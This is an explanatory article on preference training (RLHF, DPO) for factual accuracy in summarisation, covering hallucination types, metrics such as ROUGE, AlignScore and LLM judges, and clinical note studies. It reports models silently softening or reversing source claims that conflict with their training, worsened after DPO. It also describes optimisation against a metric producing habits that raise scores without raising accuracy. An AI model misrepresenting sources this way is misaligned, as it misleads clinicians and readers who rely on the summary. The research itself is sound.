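# Preference-based optimisation for factual accuracy in language model summarisation

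## Factual errors in summaries and how preference training works

Preference-based optimisation trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same input, with one output in each pair labelled as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better ones. Developers of chat assistants use labels that mostly reflect helpfulness and safety. Summarisation researchers use the technique more narrowly, labelling the more accurate of two summaries as better so that the model learns not to add to or alter the content of the source document. The main experiments used models with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

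An invented hospital note can serve as the *source*, the document that a summary condenses:

> A 67-year-old man came to the emergency department with two days of chest pain. An electrocardiogram and blood tests ruled out a heart attack. Doctors diagnosed acid reflux, prescribed omeprazole and sent him home the next morning.

Here are two summaries of it.

> **A.** A 67-year-old man with chest pain had acid reflux, not a heart attack. He went home the next day on omeprazole.

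> **B.** A 67-year-old man with chest pain had a heart attack. He went home the next day on omeprazole and will see a cardiologist in two weeks.

Summary B is as fluent as A and shares most of its words, but it contains two errors, or *hallucinations*. The heart attack is an *intrinsic* hallucination, because the source contradicts it. The cardiologist's appointment is an *extrinsic* one, because it may be real but the source neither supports it nor rules it out. A summary with neither kind of error has *factual consistency* with its source, which many papers call faithfulness.

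Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses information in the document and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds information from outside it. This mostly matches the distinction between contradicted and unsupported statements. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) depart much further from that distinction in *HalluLens*. They reserve "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and count anything in a summary that the input does not support as intrinsic. Under their definition, the cardiologist's appointment would change category.

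### Consistency with the source and truth about the world

Suppose the note were wrong and the man did have a heart attack. Summary A would then be consistent with its source but false, while the diagnosis in B would be true but still a hallucination. Bang and colleagues insist on separating the two properties because checking consistency requires only the source, while checking truth requires an authority outside the system, which can be hard to choose and sometimes controversial.

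Maynez and colleagues were more lenient. They observed that good human summarisers draw on background knowledge, so they accepted unsupported additions that are true and improve the summary. This exception mattered less than it might seem, at least for the models of 2020, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous. For the best system, a network built on Google's BERT model, 26.9% of summaries were free of hallucinations, and also counting those with true additions raised the figure only to 34.7%.

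Newer models have learned far more about the world, which creates the opposite problem. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the truth of the central claim. One version of each pair agreed with what a model had learned in training and the other conflicted with it. When language models summarised both, every aligned model was less faithful to the conflicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points with a plain prompt. Some summaries softened the claim, and others reversed it without indicating the change. A model can therefore misrepresent a document because what it has learned about the world is correct, which is still a failure for a clinician who needs to know what a record contains or a researcher surveying claims in order to refute them.

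### Why supervised fine-tuning leaves errors

The usual way to teach a model to summarise is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Its training data are sources paired with *reference summaries*, which people wrote, and the model learns to reproduce each reference one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a source $x$ and a reference $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

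where $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after the source and the earlier part of the reference.

The loss at each token depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose the reference diagnosis is "reflux" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1. The loss at that point is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. The model might give the remaining 0.9 to "heartburn", which would do little harm, or to "infarction", a false diagnosis, and the loss would be 2.3 either way. It would also be 2.3 if the model gave 0.1 to "went" in "went home" and 0.9 to some clumsier verb. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that maximum-likelihood training does not distinguish between making up facts and picking the wrong synonym.

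They added two more. The first is that the loss rewards a model for imitating every human-written summary, including the bad ones. The second is that the model always continues a human-written text in training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. For example, once the model has written "had a heart attack", it is very likely to continue with a visit to the cardiologist.

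The reference summaries are a source of error. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark unsupported passages in summaries that four neural systems and the BBC's own journalists had written of 500 BBC news articles. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word of it. By that test, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinated content, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% for the systems. The journalists knew the story, so their additions were presumably true. A model that imitates them learns to add similar details without knowing the story, which fits the high error rate among its additions.

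But noisy references cannot be the whole explanation. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and in 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems', so the models misrepresented information in the source at more than twice the human rate. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood training the fundamental reason for hallucinated summaries. That is probably too strong, because Maynez and colleagues trained all their systems on the same objective and references, and the one with a pretrained encoder and decoder was still the most faithful.

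The BBC articles come from XSum, one of three collections used repeatedly in this research. In all three, the people who wrote the summaries knew things that weren't in the source.

- **XSum** holds 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, took each article's professionally written opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. About 36% of the distinct words in the summaries do not occur in the articles, against 17% in a comparable collection from CNN.
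- **TL;DR** (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") consists of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.
- **MIMIC** is a series of databases of de-identified patient records from a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current one, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe, covers admissions from 2008 to 2019. Its free-text companion, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues' *MIMIC-IV-Note* (2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries for 145,915 patients, with three underscores wherever a name or other identifier stood.

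### Preference pairs and reward models

A *preference pair* consists of a source $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The rejected summary provides a wrong answer, which the SFT loss lacks. Summaries A and B above would make a good pair because they differ in little except the errors. Pairs can also take less work to collect than references, since people often find it easier to judge which of two texts is better than to write a good one.

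To turn such labels into a training signal, most methods rely on a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that each summary has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one summary winning depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

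Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all summaries of a source leaves these probabilities unchanged.

The model is a strong simplification because it reduces everything that makes one summary better than another to a single number. A label also doesn't record the labeller's reason, so rejecting B for its false diagnosis produces the same data as rejecting it for being longer.

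*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a second network, the *reward model*, which estimates the hidden score. Stiennon and colleagues started from a copy of their SFT model and added a layer that outputs one number. They then adjusted the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the labelled pairs. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the rejected one.

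In the next stage the summariser itself, now called the *policy* $\pi$, learns to write summaries that score highly. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score as the reward. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a summary more likely than the SFT model did. Its average over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained, since a high score on other text may mean little.

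The optimisation algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a summary, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score from each point in the text. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of the others, in steps of limited size, and repeats the process with new summaries. Because the reward model gives one score for the whole text, the score doesn't identify the words "heart attack" as the error, and PPO needs many samples to isolate the tokens that lowered it.

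### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

PPO is awkward to run because it needs the policy, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value function together, and it must generate fresh text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which targets the same objective with an ordinary classification loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor text generation during training. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and DPO did at least as well as PPO on Reddit summaries.

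Begin with the goal of RLHF, a high reward at a limited distance from a frozen *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Write the KL divergence out as an average and divide by $-\beta$. The maximum becomes a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

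Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the quantity to minimise turns into

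$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)\big].$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

In the formula, a larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of reward differences. If one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its relative probability is multiplied by $e$, about 2.7, at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only about 1.2 at $\beta = 0.5$.

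Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first logarithm compares how likely the best policy and the reference model make the summary. Call it the summary's *log-ratio* and write it $h^*(x,y)$, so that the reward is $\beta h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both summaries in a pair have the same source, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and in the subtraction it disappears:

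$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(x,y_w) - h^*(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

What remains is an expression for the probability of a human label that contains no reward model at all. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, so that the log-ratio becomes $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. Choose the model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss, again averaged over pairs:

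$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

DPO is exactly equivalent to RLHF only under the derivation's assumptions that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels and that the policy can take any form. In practice, PPO also repeatedly evaluates the policy on summaries it has just written, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs that another model may have written.

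### A worked example

Let A be the preferred summary and B the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. When training starts, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin between them are 0, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, about 0.69.

Suppose that partway through training, the log-ratio for A has risen to +2 and the log-ratio for B has fallen to −3. The model now gives A about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and B about a twentieth. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.62 that A wins, and the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or about 0.47. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that both Rafailov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used on TL;DR, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, and the model would have little left to learn from the pair.

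A and B both begin "A 67-year-old man with chest pain had". These words add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel, so the pair can first make a difference at the diagnosis, as intended. Two summaries by different writers would diverge from the first word, which would mix the signal about the diagnosis with signals about style and length.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down. The size of the step is weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 later. If the model had moved the wrong way, to −3 for A and +2 for B, the weight would be 0.62. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the model degenerated, and one of its summaries of a Reddit post kept repeating the word "when". The loss depends only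 on the gap between the log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, and the preferred text can become less likely during training.

The DPO loss has no term for accuracy, so DPO makes a summariser more faithful only if the labels favour faithful summaries. General-purpose preference data may make it less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and conflicting sources across the training stages of several open models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the gap was 4.2 percentage points after SFT and 31.2 after DPO. On sources with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. They suggest that faithful summaries of objectionable sources had been labelled as rejected for safety reasons. This can explain only part of the effect, because in a controlled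 run without safety data, DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap, on top of the 8.7 from SFT.

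## How the factual accuracy of a summary is measured

Preference training uses a measure of factual accuracy twice, first to label the preference pairs and then to evaluate the trained model. Expert judgement is the best available measure for both, but it is slow and expensive, so most experiments rely on automatic measures. Some of these compare the summary with a human-written reference, and others compare it with the source. Reference-based measures are at a disadvantage because a statement can only be identified as a hallucination by checking it against the source.

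### Overlap with a reference

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that occurs in the same order in both texts. Dividing the count by the number of words in the summary, or pairs for ROUGE-2, gives the precision $P$. Dividing it by the corresponding number for the reference gives the recall $R$. The usual score combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

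The reference is summary A of the invented hospital note: "A 67-year-old man with chest pain had acid reflux, not a heart attack. He went home the next day on omeprazole." The following summary swaps the two diagnoses.

> **C.** A 67-year-old man with chest pain had a heart attack, not acid reflux. He went home the next day on omeprazole.

C has the same 21 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1.00. The different word order lowers its ROUGE-2 score to 0.80 and its ROUGE-L score to 0.86, but these are still very high for a summary that reverses the diagnosis.

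Clinical researchers often count medical concepts instead of words. UMLS-F1 and MEDCON look up the terms of both texts in the Unified Medical Language System and compute $F_1$ over the resulting codes. This US government vocabulary gives synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same code. MEDCON counts only certain kinds of concept, such as disorders and drugs. However, the codes don't record whether the patient had the disease or the doctors ruled it out. C mentions the same four concepts as the reference (chest pain, acid reflux, heart attack and omeprazole), so it again scores 1.00.

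*Claim-level verification* splits a summary into single statements and checks each one against the source. C makes about six: the patient is a 67-year-old man, he had chest pain, he had a heart attack, he did not have acid reflux, he went home the next day, and he went home on omeprazole. The source supports four of them. A faithful summary in other words shows the opposite pattern:

> **D.** Doctors blamed acid reflux for his chest pain after tests excluded myocardial infarction, and discharged him on omeprazole.

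| Measure | C (diagnoses swapped) | D (faithful paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 against A | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Concept overlap with A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of claims the source supports | 0.67 | 1.00 |

ROUGE-1 scores C, the wrong summary, much higher than D, concept overlap scores the two equally, and only the claim check scores D higher. C's claim-check score of 0.67 is still generous, because a false diagnosis counts the same as the patient's age. The score also depends on how the summary is split into claims. If "a heart attack, not acid reflux" counts as one claim, C scores 0.80.

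A summary can also achieve a high share of supported claims by saying very little. For example, "A man had chest pain" scores 1.00. Any such measure therefore needs to be paired with a measure of *coverage*, the amount of checkable information from the source that the summary keeps. Overlap with a reference summary can roughly indicate coverage if the reference is good, but XSum's references often aren't, because so many of these journalist-written summaries contain unsupported details.

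### Checks against the source

The most common automatic checks are based on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of lightweight detectors, Falke and colleagues first applied NLI to summaries in 2019 and found that models trained on the standard NLI datasets transferred poorly.

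Later work changed the training data and the unit of comparison. FactCC, which Kryściński and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a classifier trained on sentences that a program had corrupted, for instance by exchanging names or numbers. Its training errors are therefore simpler than many that a language model makes. SummaC, by Laban and colleagues (2022), compares sentences. In its simplest form, each summary sentence $s_j$ receives the entailment score $e$ of the source sentence $d_i$ that supports it best, and the summary receives the average over its $n$ sentences:

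$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, e(d_i, s_j).$$

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) works the same way but uses longer chunks of the source instead of single sentences, and a model trained on several related tasks as well as NLI. It is the most common metric in preference experiments, usually reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

The formula has two weaknesses. Because it uses only the best single match, it can give a low score to a true statement whose evidence lies in two distant passages, although longer chunks reduce this problem. Averaging also dilutes serious errors. If four sentences in a five-sentence summary score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.05, the average is 0.77, which could easily be higher than the score of an error-free summary whose wording is further from the source.

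In question-answering metrics, a program picks key phrases from the summary and writes a question for each, and a second model answers the questions from the source. For C, a question might be "What did the man have?", and the mismatch between "heart attack" and "acid reflux" would reveal the error. These metrics miss mistakes that no question covers. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) leaves them out of its training signal because of the computation they require, and because they need a question generator trained on the same kind of text, which does not exist for TL;DR.

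FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), popularised claim-level verification. It breaks a text into short "atomic" facts, retrieves evidence for each from a trusted collection, and reports the share that the evidence supports. For summaries, the source document replaces the collection. Its successors mostly change the checker. RAGAS uses a language model to check the list of claims, while MiniCheck is a small detector trained partly on synthetic errors written by GPT-4. Splitting the text can introduce errors, because a claim can lose the context that made it true. For example, "He had no symptoms" may be correct for the morning of discharge but false for the day of admission.

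An *LLM judge* is a general language model instructed to find unsupported content, either in the whole summary or claim by claim. It needs no special training and can explain its verdicts, but it is sensitive to its instructions, which matters a great deal in medicine.

### Agreement with human labels

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the main detectors on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. AggreFact contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, and the other three contain summaries by newer models. The hardest is FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarised by ten different language models from 2023 and 2024. Its creators chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed. Annotators marked content as "benign" if it was unsupported but true, "unwanted" if it was otherwise unsupported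 or contradictory, and "questionable" if the case was unclear. Tamber and colleagues kept only the summaries that were clearly unwanted or clearly consistent.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of consistent summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector (balanced accuracy, %) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
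|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| AlignScore-large, claim by claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The GPT-4o row uses the best of three prompts, and its 77.4% was the highest average of any method. AlignScore did reasonably well on the older summaries but little better than guessing on two of the newer sets. This is a problem for a field that relies on it, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold between a pass and a fail. A metric with a badly placed threshold can still rank two summaries of the same source correctly, which is all that a preference pair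 requires. The FaithBench column also overstates how hard ordinary summaries are to judge. Its creators used detectors including HHEM and GPT-4o to pick the contested articles, so the sample is biased against those detectors in particular.

Splitting summaries into claims raised AlignScore-large's average score by almost seven points. It did not help GPT-4o, which averaged 73.0% on lists of claims, but its prompt had also changed.

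Human-annotated examples improved the judge's accuracy most. In *FaithJudge*, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, the judge is given the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks, before it grades the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt to 84.0%. The judge correctly flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. The method requires annotated summaries of the same article, so it suits a fixed benchmark much better than a new set of hospital records.

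All these figures treat the human labels as correct. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that a human label for a whole summary is an unreliable guide to the faithfulness of its individual sentences. In one case from its manual review, a summary attributes cloud services to a company called Saffron Edge, which the source never mentions. Some benchmarks also convert ratings into yes-or-no labels. For one of its datasets, DiverSumm counts a summary as faithful only if most annotators gave it the top score. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites work by Nahum and colleagues in which human re-annotation substantially changed the results. Some of the detectors' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

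### Error rates of recent models

The best-known public ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to medicine, and the company's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In November 2025, Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

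The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives another set of figures, for slightly older models: 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two rankings use different texts and different judges, so a gap between them is weak evidence about the models. All of these models now have successors.

Measured hallucination rates are less reliable than the ranking of models based on them. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination and that a detector has the same error rates as FaithJudge had on FaithBench. It would correctly flag about 4% of all summaries and wrongly flag about 13%. The measured rate would be 17%, and three quarters of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucination. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary articles, but they make up a larger share of flagged summaries as the summariser improves.

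*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar problem when it checked answers about heart disease claim by claim. In an audit, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims that the verifier had refuted were true hallucinations. Two independent verifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact figures may not carry over to summaries, because the task was question answering and the verifier had only five short passages to check claims against. But a preference pair built on one refuted claim could easily have the wrong response labelled as preferred.

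Vectara's prompt also tells models "Do not infer", a rule that would make little sense for a doctor's notes.

### What counts as an error in a clinical note

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The rates vary partly because some models are better than others, and partly because studies define errors differently and count them in different units.

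The low figure matches the result of the largest manual evaluation, at the time, of clinical notes written by language models. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts, mostly of mock primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the prompt and the workflow. For each note, two of the 50 participating doctors compared every sentence with the transcript and looked for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

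Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. About 30% were negations, in which the note denied something clinically relevant, and the rest mixed up contexts or invented a cause. Omissions were more frequent, at 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but only 17% of them were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% look small because they are calculated per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations each, so a benchmark that fails a whole summary for a single error would give a far higher rate for the same notes. Much of any consultation is small talk, so the share of relevant content omitted was higher than 3.45%.

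The annotation was detailed enough to distinguish changes that improved the notes from changes that made them worse. When a structured prompt was revised, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 over 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. When GPT-4 was made to extract a list of facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for the first version of the structured prompt. Notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product the experiments were meant to improve, and they tested only one model.

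Expert ratings are an alternative that takes less work but provides less information. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians scored correctness from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.52 for the model's notes and 4.90 for the physicians'. These scores don't identify which statements were wrong, so they are of little use for building a preference pair around a specific error.

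The definition of an error can matter more than the method of counting. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a SOAP note (the standard format, with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections) for each of 100 consultation transcripts. An LLM judge then graded the notes under two sets of rules. Under the strict rules, anything not directly stated in the conversation counted as a hallucination, and the average rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and diagnoses that a trained clinician would reasonably infer. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

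Many of the strict judge's rejections were plainly wrong. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "no vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the transcript gave the brand name, Zestril. Others concerned inferences. One note listed peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, though the doctor never used the term. The patient took ibuprofen daily and described burning stomach pain, and the doctor ordered a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The strict judge rejected this diagnosis and the lenient judge accepted it, but both rejected an invented family history of colorectal cancer.

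The fall from 35% to 9% does not isolate the effect of inference, because the second judge could also look up terms in medical databases, search the whole conversation's facts for support and follow a five-step procedure in which "hallucinated" was the last resort. The judge and the humans may also have flagged different claims despite their similar averages, since a judge that missed every real error and flagged an equal number of valid statements would still match the human rate.

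Some of the accepted statements are also debatable. One note lists "Alert, in no acute distress" as an examination finding, though nobody said it in the consultation. The same note gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. He had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the figure depends on a quantity he never mentioned. It neither paraphrases nor contradicts what he said, and a later reader could not tell that a model had supplied it.

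A yes-or-no label handles such cases badly. Abridge, which makes software for clinical notes, has internal guidelines that place each claim on a scale from directly supported to contradicted, with steps in between for reasonable and questionable inference, and grade the severity of unsupported claims separately. Vachhani and colleagues warn that penalising valid inference may suppress reasoning that a good note needs. In preference training, pairs labelled by their strict judge would teach a model to leave out diagnoses that the doctor implied but did not name. A judge that is too generous would fail to penalise confident guesses.

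General-purpose hallucination detectors may not work for conversations between patients and clinicians. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) describes their applicability to this setting as uncertain and introduces two datasets to test it.

### Training and grading with the same metric

Suppose a metric's score for a summary is the sum of its true accuracy and the metric's own error, $m = a + e$. When a program uses $m$ to pick the better of two summaries, it selects partly for accuracy and partly for errors in the summary's favour. If $a$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected difference in accuracy between the preferred and the rejected summary is

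$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta a \mid \Delta m] = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta m.$$

With equal variances, half of the gap in score reflects a real difference in accuracy, and DPO does not separate it from the half due to metric error. For example, if the metric overrates sentences copied from the source, the preferred summaries will contain more copying, and the model will learn to copy. Grading the trained model with $m$ then counts everything it learned as an improvement in accuracy, including habits that raise the score without improving accuracy.

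A higher score on the training metric is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked, but weak evidence that the summaries became more accurate. A second metric is more helpful the less its errors are related to those of the first. In the example with equal variances, a metric with fully independent errors would, on average, register only the half of the score gap between paired summaries that reflects a real difference in accuracy.

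Ye and colleagues use different tools for labelling and grading. They label preference pairs with SummaC and SBERTScore, which compares the meanings of whole sentences using numerical representations, and keep only the pairs on which both agree. They grade the results with AlignScore, FactCC and ChatGPT. The separation is incomplete, because SummaC, AlignScore and FactCC are all entailment models and may well miss the same errors. ChatGPT is a more independent check than AlignScore or FactCC. The VERI-DPO experiment on hospital-course summaries likewise used two judges.

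Two automatic judges can agree and both be wrong in the same way, so having people check a sample of summaries remains the strongest test. These readers should not know which model wrote which summary, and they need to check individual statements against the source, because people who give only an overall preference often overlook factual errors. It also helps to count omissions, as Asgari and colleagues did, because the easiest way to improve almost any of these scores is to write less.

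## Human comparisons of Reddit summaries

OpenAI established preference training for summaries with an experiment in 2020. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the models trained on their choices wrote summaries that people liked much better. But the labellers judged overall quality, which includes more than accuracy. OpenAI's own ratings suggest that the summaries also became more accurate, but later automatic measurements of other models mostly suggest the opposite.

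### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

Several of the researchers had tried the same thing in 2019, with a disappointing result. Their labellers tended to favour summaries that copied from the source, so the model learned to copy. The researchers did not share the labellers' good opinion of its summaries.

For the new experiment, Stiennon and colleagues supervised the labelling much more closely. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on.

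A labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with no fixed rule for trading one off against another.

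One difficult comparison involved a post by a woman who dreaded shopping for wedding dresses because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never explicitly said. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the situation. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts were.

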